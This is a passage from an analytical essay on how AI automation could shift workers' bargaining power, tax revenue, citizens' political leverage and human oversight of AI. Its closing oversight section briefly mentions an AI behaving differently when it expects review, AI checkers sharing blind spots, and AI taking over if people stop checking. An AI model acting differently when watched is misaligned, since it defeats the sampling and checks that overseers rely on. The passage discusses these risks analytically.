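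The settlement raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won. The company had offered 80,000 and the union had asked for 149,600, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders. The strikers moved the company less than a third of the way from its offer to their demand. They did better on bonuses, and the union values the whole package at about 41 million won per worker. Hyundai also dropped ten legal cases seeking damages from the union or the seizure of its assets, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026).

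Hyundai's union did not get the veto it wanted over robots. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports only an agreement to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses. Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects and to hire 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, present the deal as a trade between the pace of automation and job security. The job security looks modest, since the World Socialist Web Site puts job losses at Hyundai over the past decade at nearly 10,000.

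The union's position is weaker because its members can stop Hyundai's factories in South Korea but not the one in Georgia, where the company can learn what its robots do well. If the robots work well there, Hyundai will have a stronger position in its next Korean negotiations. The two sides are also considering fixed monthly pay for production workers, which would protect their income if robots reduced overtime and night shifts (*Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026)). This would reduce the income that current workers lose to automation, but it would not help people Hyundai never hires because it uses robots instead.

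### Chip plants, power and building sites

Workers at South Korea's memory-chip makers have won far more money with less disruption. SK hynix agreed, without a strike, to share 10% of its operating profit with staff. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, reports that expected profits of 250 trillion won would give about 35,000 employees roughly 700 million won (about $500,000) each. That is about 17 times the value of the Hyundai package.

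The difference probably has more to do with profits than with militancy. A strike at a chip plant would be very expensive while AI companies are buying all the memory they can get, so the employer has a strong reason to settle and the money to do so. Carmakers have thinner margins. Leverage over a highly profitable company is worth more, and this favours workers in the industries that supply AI.

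The same kind of deal split the workforce at Samsung Electronics. Its union demanded a larger share of the chip division's profits (Chandran and Popko, 2026, *Who corners AI profits?*). An agreement in May 2026 gave chip workers a standing bonus paid entirely in shares (류, 2026, *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나*). Some got up to 100 times as much as colleagues who made smartphones. About 18,000 people left the union (Tech Times, 2026, *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses*), and it lost the majority status that had strengthened its bargaining position (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

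Workers who can stop production today might lose that power when robots improve, but if they were paid in shares, they would keep the shares and continue to receive part of the profits. Even so, SK hynix employees rejected a plan to pay 60% of their bonus in shares and accepted half, with 57% in favour (*SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash, half in shares* (Nam, 2026)). Cash is safer for someone whose job and savings would otherwise depend on the same company.

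Workers who build data centres rely more on scarcity. Their pay is high mostly because contractors are outbidding each other for them. American electricians usually train for four or five years, so their numbers can't grow quickly when demand suddenly rises. Contractors can raise pay to attract electricians from other work, but then homes and hospitals have to wait longer or pay more too.

Electricians building a data centre also have some leverage from being able to stop work, because expensive chips earn nothing until the building has electricity. They lose that leverage when construction ends. A finished data centre needs far fewer workers, although the few who maintain its power and cooling could cause very costly interruptions.

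Workers who run the electricity grid could stop almost everything, so the law often limits their right to strike, which may take away much of their bargaining power. The International Labour Organization treats electricity as an essential service, in which governments may restrict or prohibit strikes because an outage can endanger lives.

### What happened after the pandemic

The pandemic partly resembled the interval between digital and physical automation, because it separated people who could work from home from those who had to be on site. At first, on-site workers gained little from being essential. The supermarket chain Kroger introduced an extra $2 an hour in the spring of 2020 and ended it in May. According to S&P Global, West Coast dockworkers later shared a one-time bonus of $70 million for working through the pandemic. That was about $3,200 for each of roughly 22,000 people. Their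 union was less successful in undoing earlier concessions on automation.

Low-paid workers gained more once employers ran short of staff. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Dube and McGrew found that rising pay at the bottom had reversed about a third of the post-1980 growth in the gap between high and low American wages. Young workers without degrees gained most, often by changing jobs. Workers had this power because labor was scarce, and they used it individually rather than through strikes.

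Some of the higher pay lasted. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calculated that low-wage workers earned about 15% more in 2024 than in 2019 after inflation. But their unusually fast raises had ended by 2025, and they had not organised much in the meantime. The share of American employees in a union fell from 10.3% in 2019 to 9.9% in 2024. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York voted for a union in 2022 and still had no contract two years later.

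US railway workers failed to win paid sick leave by threatening to strike in 2022. Members of four of the twelve rail unions had rejected a proposed contract, largely because it lacked that leave. A strike would have halted much of the country's freight, so Congress imposed the contract in December, including its 24% raise over five years.

Comparing the interval with the pandemic is too hopeful in one respect. During the pandemic, most office workers kept their jobs and stayed at home, so they did not compete for work in warehouses or restaurants. Government payments also made it easier for people to turn down bad jobs, and Silver counts that ability as a source of scarcity power. If AI replaced office workers, many would need physical jobs, and they would have less money to spend on what physical workers produce.

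### What could wear the power down

In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, Wangers (2026) expects displaced office workers to be told to "learn a trade". Even a small response would overwhelm some trades. If 37% of 160 million American workers could do their jobs from home, that is about 59 million people. One percent of them would be 590,000, compared with roughly 800,000 electricians working today.

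Workers displaced from digital jobs could not all become electricians quickly, because apprentices need experienced people to teach them and most states require licences. These barriers would protect pay in the licensed trades for some years. They would also push newcomers towards warehouses, kitchens and care work, which are easier to enter and already pay less, and could make crowding there worse.

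AI guidance could let novices do skilled work. Silver's account of the assembly line suggests that workers might then lose the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills but keep the power to stop production. But strikers who are easy to replace need to keep replacements out. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied General Motors plants for 44 days, and the company recognised their union. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled that employers could dismiss workers who occupied a plant. American workers who relied on AI for their skills would therefore be easy to replace, as the old assembly-line workers were, but would lack their most effective tactic. They would keep more power where mistakes are dangerous, such as around high-voltage equipment, because few employers would send in beginners during a strike.

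American law limits strikes in other ways. Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. The act also prohibits most strikes in support of workers at another company, so electricians at a power firm usually could not strike on behalf of accountants at a different firm. The dock clerks avoid this problem because they share an employer and a union with the crane operators.

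Politicians do not always use these powers. Joe Biden refused to invoke Taft–Hartley against the dockworkers in 2024, and Labor Notes reports that Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported them on automation. Courts can order strikers back to work, but it is much harder for them to suppress the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills, because they cannot stop an electrician from leaving for a better-paid site.

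Low union membership may limit workers' bargaining power more than the law does. A single crane operator who stops work is likely to lose the job, while a thousand acting together can close a port. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that governments could rebuild workers' power by protecting the right to organise and keeping unemployment low. They point to the late 1990s, when low unemployment brought ordinary workers healthy raises even as the internet spread rapidly.

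Bivens and Zipperer's example of the internet is good evidence that new technology need not hold down pay. It is less reassuring about AI, because the internet left people with plenty of other digital work to do. Low unemployment would be much harder to maintain if software could take most of the new office jobs as well, and they accept that AI might be different. Their argument still applies to physical workers, however, because employers would continue to need them and better labour law could help them bargain.

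Successful bargaining also gives employers a stronger reason to buy robots, which would save them the cost of both strikes and higher wages. According to Labor Notes, port employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of industrial action. If a tenth of the sales Hyundai lost to the 2026 strikes would have been profit, the strikes cost it about $170 million, enough to buy 1,700 robots at $100,000 each.

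But employers who want robots still need ones that can do the job, and Hyundai had announced its humanoids before the strikes began. Wright also argues that strong unions can sometimes help employers, because workers who feel secure may accept new machines more readily and help make them productive. He expects employers' interests to suffer as workers gain power from a low starting point, then to recover once workers are strong enough for both sides to gain from cooperation. Unions would then give employers less reason to replace people in countries where unions are already powerful. This argument would be weaker if robots eventually needed no cooperation from workers.

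How much any single agreement can help depends on how quickly robots spread. In the fast production scenario, there would be enough robots to match American physical labour in late 2031, about a year after the dock contract expires. If robots spread more slowly, dockworkers could negotiate several more contracts from a strong position.

### Whose leverage would it be?

The groups with the strongest bargaining positions are small. The 2024 dockworkers' contract covers 24,000 people, about one in 7,000 American workers. By contrast, the United States has about four million home health and personal care aides, whose median pay is around $35,000 a year. Robots would probably struggle with much of this work, so aides may keep their jobs longer than many technicians. But their clients cannot pay much more, and a strike would hurt those clients long before it cost an AI company any money.

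A powerful group's gains can also come at other people's expense. Shoppers, including those who have just lost an office job, pay part of a dockworker's raise through higher import prices. Samsung's smartphone workers saw their own union win a very large sum for other workers. In both cases the employer gave up money, but this did not automatically give workers elsewhere the ability to ask for more.

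Large settlements encourage other workers to make similar demands. After Samsung gave some employees bonuses of about $400,000, unions in South Korea's car and heavy industries demanded profit-sharing and protection from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Hyundai's workers were among those asking for more, but they got far less. Samsung's example could raise their expectations, but Hyundai, as a carmaker, did not have a chip company's profits.

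People in general would benefit only if workers at the bottlenecks bargained for others as well as themselves. The dock union did this for its clerks. It would be harder to do for accountants in another industry, because they pay no dues to the dock union and the law mostly prevents dockworkers from striking to support them. During the interval, some physical workers could therefore have considerable power over their employers while most people had less than they do now.

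## Would governments still depend on their citizens?

People who lose their bargaining power at work can still vote, and a government can give them by law what an employer refuses. Whether governments would keep doing so depends on why they look after their citizens, and one possible reason is that they need them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have always relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. If AI took over all these functions, elections might continue, but governments would lose little by ignoring voters. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live off income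 such as oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. Binder also writes that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate.

Both arguments concern AI that can do almost everything. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives a reason to think that automating only digital work would change less. Borretti argues that people have political power if they can organise and can either fight or withhold work that the state needs. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the other fifth can paralyse the country. On this view, office workers have been free-riding on the leverage of lorry drivers and dockworkers, who would keep it while only digital work was automated. Borretti admits that this is hard to falsify, because democracies could look healthy until machines took over the last physical jobs. The argument also leaves out the large amount of tax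 that office workers pay.

### How much tax comes from digital work

The US federal government collected $5,235 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion, payroll taxes $1,748 billion and corporate income taxes $452 billion. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) attributes 84% of revenue to labour by counting all individual income and payroll tax. That is too high, since people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts labour's share at about three-quarters, or $3.9 trillion in 2025.

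Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of wages. If they also account for 46% of the tax on labour, they bring in about $1.8 trillion a year, just over a third of federal revenue. The true figure could be higher, because income tax rates rise with pay, or lower, because Social Security tax applies only to pay below a ceiling.

The government would lose the whole $1.8 trillion only if nobody who lost a digital job found another and physical workers' pay stayed the same. The table shows other outcomes based on the earlier wage examples, with average tax rates unchanged. The last two rows assume that AI supplies 100 times as much digital work as people do now.

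| People who lose digital jobs | Pay in physical jobs | Federal tax on labour |
|---|---|---|
| None find other work | Unchanged | $2.1 trillion |
| Half move into physical jobs | Unchanged | $2.7 trillion |
| Half move into physical jobs | 1.4 times today's (elasticity of 10) | $3.9 trillion |
| Half move into physical jobs | 3.4 times today's (elasticity of 0.5) | $9.2 trillion |

In the third row, workers pay as much tax as they do now, but the economy has grown 43-fold and the owners of AI receive more than 40 times as much income as all workers. Taxing the owners at a fortieth of the workers' rate would raise as much as all the taxes on labour. The government could therefore stop depending on workers' taxes without workers paying any less. In the last row, the government depends on workers' taxes more than it does now, because nearly all income still goes to physical workers.

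### Could taxes on profits replace it?

The first two rows are more likely early in the interval. Corporate tax receipts would have to rise fivefold to replace $1.8 trillion. Part of that rise would happen automatically, since companies that stopped paying wages would make larger profits. But Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If each dollar that moved from wages to profits brought in half as much tax, the government would still be short by about $0.9 trillion a year. That would increase the 2026 deficit by nearly half, when it was already the largest in five years according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

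The top federal tax rates are 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Corporate profits can be taxed twice, so if a company pays 21% and a shareholder then pays 23.8% of what is left, the government gets almost 40% in total. However, retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter many shareholders from the second tax, and investors who never sell their shares can avoid tax on the gains.

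Corporate tax receipts have fallen during the AI boom. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows receipts of $197 billion for the first seven months of the fiscal year, down 23% from a year earlier, while income and payroll taxes each rose by 5%. This is probably partly because a 2025 law lets companies deduct more of what they invest. A company that spends most of its income on new data centres may owe little tax for years.

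The profits might also never appear. If many firms offered equally good AI, competition would push its price down to cost and customers would get the benefit. Workers have good reasons to want cheap AI, but Price and Suresh warn that falling prices could also shrink tax receipts. Lower prices would not reduce the US government's debt of more than $40 trillion.

In forecasts of smaller changes, growth also helps the budget less than one might expect. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would add as much as $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of that year's forecast deficit. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour's share of income stayed at its 2026 level, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax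 Base* simulates an average OECD country and finds that the change in ten-year tax revenue ranges from zero to a 15% fall. Including support for displaced workers, the budget could be up to 28% worse off.

Whether growth relieves a government's budget also depends on how much public services expand. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model automation that raises the European Union's output by 12%. The deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of output if health care, education and other public services grow with demand, but shrinks by 1.5 points if services stay the same. Even with unchanged services, the deficit widens if foreigners supply the extra capital, because the income they take home escapes some of the country's taxes. Countries that buy their AI from American companies could have this problem.

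Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, find something similar for the United States. In their mildest scenario, 30 years of faster productivity growth lowers federal debt by 39% of national output. About 30 of those 39 points come from benefits and other spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue. A government that no longer needed its citizens might find it easier to let their benefits fall behind economic growth.

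ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell sharply and kept falling for years, which ITIF thinks unlikely because displaced workers would find other jobs. Total employment has barely changed so far, which supports ITIF's view. But in the second row of the table, the government loses $1.2 trillion a year even though half of the displaced workers find jobs. ITIF's argument holds only if most of them find work at close to their old pay.

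Governments could also tax spending instead of wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, though these might fail later if AI systems used a growing share of resources. However, a consumption tax would not restore much of citizens' leverage, because if they live on government payments, taxing what they buy only returns some of the government's own money.

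Solving the revenue problem can therefore make the political one worse, because a government that succeeds in taxing AI can pay its bills without its workers. One that fails runs short of money but still needs them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The tax is sensible because displaced workers will need the money, but a state that lived on it would be in much the same position as an oil state. One difference is that an AI company can move its profits abroad, while an oil field cannot leave the country. The government might end up depending on a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers.

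### Soldiers, police and officials

Governments could automate surveillance well before they could automate arrests. Software can read messages and match faces to names, but searching a house or holding back a crowd is physical work. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do much of that surveillance with a small staff. But surveillance did not save the East German regime. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the armed forces facing them did not open fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Until governments could automate the physical work too, they would still need people to do it, and those people could refuse.

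Cheap surveillance would weaken the ability to organise, which is the other half of Borretti's account. Crane operators could still close a port if they agreed to do it, but agreeing would be harder if software could identify the organisers of a strike before it began. Borretti thinks Soviet workers, who were literate and economically essential, could not use their leverage to win political rights because they could not organise.

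Automation would change armies unevenly. Steering a drone through a screen is digital work, so AI could replace many pilots early, removing people who might refuse a target on grounds of conscience. People would still have to load, repair and supply the drones and hold captured ground. A government might therefore need fewer soldiers and could pay them more to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states already use their wealth to secure the loyalty of the military and other elites.

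Most officials do work they could do from home, such as assessing tax returns, deciding benefit claims and drafting rules. They can delay an illegal order, leak it or refuse to sign it. Officials can also be corrupt or prejudiced, and software might treat people more evenly. But with software doing the work, a minister who wanted to take benefits away from political opponents would no longer need thousands of clerks to cooperate. This check on governments could disappear years before robots could make arrests.

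### Does oil wealth weaken democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that made them undemocratic before anyone found it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Some of their results suggested that it made them less authoritarian.

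Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began receiving money that foreign companies had previously kept as profit. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil made a change to democracy less likely after that. Their reply is plausible because the theory concerns who receives the money, not how much oil is in the ground. But choosing where to split the data after seeing the earlier results weakens the evidence.

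If Andersen and Ross are right, oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which is reassuring for established democracies. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs their labour, so it does not show what happens when a government needs neither taxes nor labour from its citizens.

A field experiment gives more direct evidence that taxation makes people demand a say. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a Congolese city where the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit evaluations of the government, an increase of nearly a third. The study does not show that the government gave them more power as a result.

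The Gulf states also show that a government can need people's work without giving them rights. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. They do most of the physical work, yet they cannot vote and risk deportation if they organise. Physical workers elsewhere would be in a much better position during the interval if they already had the vote.

### Did people win the vote because rulers needed them?

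In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. A ruler facing an angry crowd can promise to spend more on the poor, but the crowd knows he may break the promise once they disperse. The vote makes the promise more credible because people can enforce it later without revolting. The theory closely fits the interval between digital and physical automation, when physical workers would have strong leverage for a limited time and a reason to exchange it for something lasting.

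Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using European data from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by uprisings in neighbouring countries, because a government's own reforms were unlikely to have caused those. Countries were more likely to widen the vote after such uprisings. Aidt and Raphaël Franck found a similar pattern within England in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Places close to the farm labourers' Captain Swing riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament widened the vote the next year, but mainly for the middle class, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

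Fear of revolt explains some extensions of the vote well, but not all of them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 with no revolution in prospect and no need for women soldiers. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) argues that many members of Britain's elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to provide things like clean water instead of favours to a few supporters.

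The evidence on mass armies is also mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some sign that wars led to wider voting rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had fought, and the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. But the Soviet Union conscripted huge armies without holding free elections. Young Americans kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973, so keeping a right may take much less leverage than winning it.

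### How long could rights outlast leverage?

In *AI & Jobs*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes three views of what would happen to people's rights and incomes under full automation. On the "thin veneer" view, democracy and welfare exist only because workers could otherwise strike or revolt, so governments and owners would abandon both once they no longer needed workers. On the "deep utopia" view, people want to look after each other and would do so because AI would make it so cheap. Leicht favours a "thick veneer" view, on which laws and habits would survive the loss of leverage for some time and then decay.

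American retirees are good evidence against the view that governments support only the people whose work or military service they need. Most retirees neither work nor fight, yet Social Security and Medicare cost $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than a third of federal spending. Retirees vote in large numbers, and working people expect to need the same benefits one day. Leicht thinks this sense of shared risk holds welfare systems together and would fade if a few owners of AI supported everyone else. He points to the American cuts in foreign aid, where elected leaders ended a fairly small expense that helped people with no leverage over them.

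Leicht worries most that the decay would be so slow that people would notice it only when they could no longer reverse it. The interval between digital and physical automation could make it easier to notice, because office workers would lose much of their economic leverage first. If governments began to neglect them, physical workers would see it while they could still strike. But physical workers might not object, since an electrician whose pay had doubled could come to resent paying taxes to support former accountants.

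Matthew Barnett questions whether losing relative power would matter so much. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, because the whole economy grew. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions, and each person is already far weaker than the rest of society but relies on the law for protection. Many citizens of rich Gulf states live well with little political power, which supports part of Barnett's case.

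Barnett's argument shows that losing power need not cause poverty, but it depends on the law continuing to protect people who cannot defend that law themselves. British aristocrats kept much of their land, while Russian aristocrats lost theirs in 1917. Citizens of Kuwait kept their benefits when the emir suspended parliament in 2024, but they could not have voted him out if he had cut those benefits. Many office workers also have less to fall back on than an aristocrat did, since their most valuable asset is often their ability to work.

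### Securing something lasting

Alaska shows how a public share in a new source of wealth can work, and how long it can take to set up. Companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create a fund from part of the revenue, and residents received their first annual dividend in 1982, 14 years after the discovery. In the fast production scenario, robots could match American physical labour within about five years of a surge in demand. A government that began setting up a public share only when office jobs disappeared might be too late.

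The dividend was also less secure than the fund, because the constitution protected the money in the fund but not the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. A share in AI profits would last longer if the payments had the same legal protection as the fund, though Leicht doubts that any form of ownership is safe if its owners have no leverage.

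Legal change can be much faster when politicians agree. The states ratified the amendment lowering the American voting age about 100 days after Congress proposed it. But that amendment took nothing from anyone powerful, whereas the owners of AI companies would have a lot of money to spend on opposing a law that took part of their profits.

Displaced professionals could be a strong force on the other side. About 59 million Americans have jobs that they could do from home, and people with degrees vote more often than others. Many of these professionals know how to write laws, run campaigns and bring court cases. But they might not ask for a share in AI. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to robots became more likely to vote for radical-right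 parties, whose main promises concern immigration and the nation. Lawyers and programmers might react differently from factory workers, but they could demand protection for their own professions, as the Hollywood writers did.

Professionals would have a better chance if they campaigned with physical workers, who could still stop ports and power stations. Such alliances don't always benefit both groups equally. In the English reform of 1832, farm labourers supplied much of the threat, but the middle class got most of the new votes. Electricians and dockworkers would have reason to insist that any share in AI profits went to everyone, since robots might later take their jobs too.

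## Could people still oversee AI once it does most digital work?

Voters, strikers and ministers can respond to a problem with AI only if somebody notices it. Noticing usually means reading logs, testing code, comparing accounts or reviewing contracts, and nearly all of that is digital work. AI may therefore take over much of oversight at about the same time as it takes over the work that needs checking.

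Ajeya Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to use AI more and more in their own safety work. She said people will slow progress if they insist on checking everything, but will give AI the power to take over if they stop checking.

### Which checks software could take over first

The table covers ten occupations that involve checking other people's work. The exposure ratings are judgements about how the jobs compare, not the official BLS categories.

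| Occupation | Can people do it from home? | Likely exposure to AI | What needs someone on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing clerk | Yes | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Software tester | Yes | Very high | Trying out devices that the software controls |
| Financial examiner | Mostly | Very high | Some visits to banks |
| Compliance officer | Mostly | High | Seeing whether staff follow the rules |
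| Lawyer | Mostly | High | Some hearings and client meetings |
| Auditor | Mostly | High | Counting stock |
| Workplace safety inspector | Only the reports | Moderate | Measuring noise, dust and fumes |
| Nuclear plant inspector | Only the reports | Moderate | Watching operators and equipment |
| Building inspector | Only plans and permits | Low to moderate | Looking at wiring before a wall covers it |
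| Aircraft inspector | Rarely | Low | Finding cracks and corrosion |

EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) ranks financial examiners, who check that banks' records comply with the law, among the occupations most exposed to AI, and construction helpers among the least. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects most AI-related changes in employment to occur in a few fields, including computing, business administration and law. The testers, auditors, compliance officers and lawyers in the table work in these three fields.

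Software is already replacing some of the simplest checking. Auditing clerks check that figures add up and documents carry the right codes, and they pass large discrepancies to senior staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects that their broader occupation, with 1.5 million jobs, will shrink by 6% between 2025 and 2035 because software does many of its tasks. The bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* projects that employment in those more senior jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034. These projections assume that technology will advance at its usual pace.

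The jobs at the bottom of the table would last longest, and they matter even for checking digital records. In 1938 investigators discovered that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, much of it stock that did not exist. The auditors had approved the accounts because the paperwork was consistent. The profession then began requiring auditors to watch companies count their stock. An AI that kept a firm's books could also make them consistent, so someone would still have to check the stock in person. But much of what AI produces, such as software or a trading strategy, can't be checked against physical goods.

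### More work than anyone can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of doing work will fall much faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K \times D}$$

where $H$ is the task's complexity, $K$ is computing power and $D$ is the knowledge that AI can draw on, both public and private. The cost of having a person verify the result is

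$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's pay, $t$ is how long it takes for a mistake to show up, and $S$ is the expert's experience. Doubling the world's computing power halves the cost of automating a task but does not make anyone more experienced. Nor does it usually make mistakes show up sooner. A programmer learns about some errors within seconds, while an investor in young companies may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

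A firm automates a task if that is cheaper than paying a person, and checks the result if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Competition pushes firms to automate them anyway, especially if others would suffer most of the harm from a failure.

The gap between how much work AI produces and how much people can review can grow quickly. Suppose a company's AI writes 100 reports a week and its staff can review all of them. The number of reports then doubles every year, while the number staff can review grows by 10% a year.

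| Year | Reports a week | Reports staff can review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 3 | 800 | 133 | 17% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 161 | 5% |

Better tools would help only for a while. If software made each reviewer ten times as fast in year five, staff could review half of the reports. Less than four years later, they would be back to reviewing 5%.

A whole country would have the same problem. If AI did 100 times as much digital work as the 59 million Americans who could do their jobs from home, and all those people reviewed it full-time, each would have about five minutes to check what used to be a full day's work. If only the country's 1.58 million accountants and auditors reviewed it, each would have less than eight seconds.

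People don't need to check everything, though. If a reviewer picks 300 reports at random and finds nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reports are faulty. That is true whether the AI wrote ten thousand reports or ten million, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with output. Financial auditors have long relied on samples for this reason.

Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. To be equally confident that fewer than one report in a million contains a catastrophic mistake, people would have to check about three million reports. Sampling can also fail if an AI behaves differently when it expects a review. Catalini and colleagues accept that people will have to sample, but they are too pessimistic in treating all unverified work as adding nothing to useful output. A correct translation is useful even if nobody checked it. In their own model,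 unverified work also does no damage if the AI does exactly what people want, so the need for checking depends on how well AI companies can achieve that.

### Where machines can check the answer

Checking is easiest in formal mathematics, where a fairly simple program can test each step of a proof. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the proof in a form a computer could check, and finished in 2014. With this method, mathematicians can accept an AI's proof even if it is too long for anyone to read. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

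This is why Catalini and colleagues argue that people can safely use a system they don't understand, provided they can verify what it produces. Protein structures are another of their examples, since a laboratory can compare a predicted shape with a real protein. This takes more time and equipment than checking a proof, but less than discovering the structure without a prediction.

Software is only partly like mathematics. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers in the cases somebody thought to test, but it may still have a security hole that matters only in an unusual situation. In medicine, mistakes can take years to show up. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness before anyone knew that it caused severe birth defects. Even if an AI designed a thousand new drugs in a week, it would still take months to see how they affected pregnancies.

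In some fields, judging the work requires knowing what people want. Software can check that an electrician's wiring plan meets the local code, and a meter can show that the finished circuit is safe, but only the family knows whether the sockets are in useful places. As more checks become automatic, human reviewers are increasingly left with questions like these and with situations nobody has measured.

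Companies could cheaply use AI to check AI in the harder fields, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems trained on similar data may share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reports. If an independent checker misses a tenth of the mistakes, 0.5% of the reports will still contain one. If the checker has the same blind spots as the AI and misses four-fifths of the mistakes, 4% of the reports will still contain one, although the company's managers may feel just as safe.

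The paper assumes that shared errors are a large problem and does not measure them. Some evidence for this assumption comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human reviewers did. Using models from different companies should reduce the danger. Having people test the checker with deliberate mistakes should also help, but only if they know what a mistake looks like.

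### Checkers who lose practice

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". In their core model, the long-run level of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If AI takes over 80% of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by 80%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with the start of this process. This finding does not yet show that there will be too few good reviewers, because today's experts are still working.

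Those experts may also help to replace themselves. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI, the correction can become training data, so the next model's drafts need a little less correction. A lawyer who refused to make corrections would achieve little alone, because another could be paid to make similar ones.

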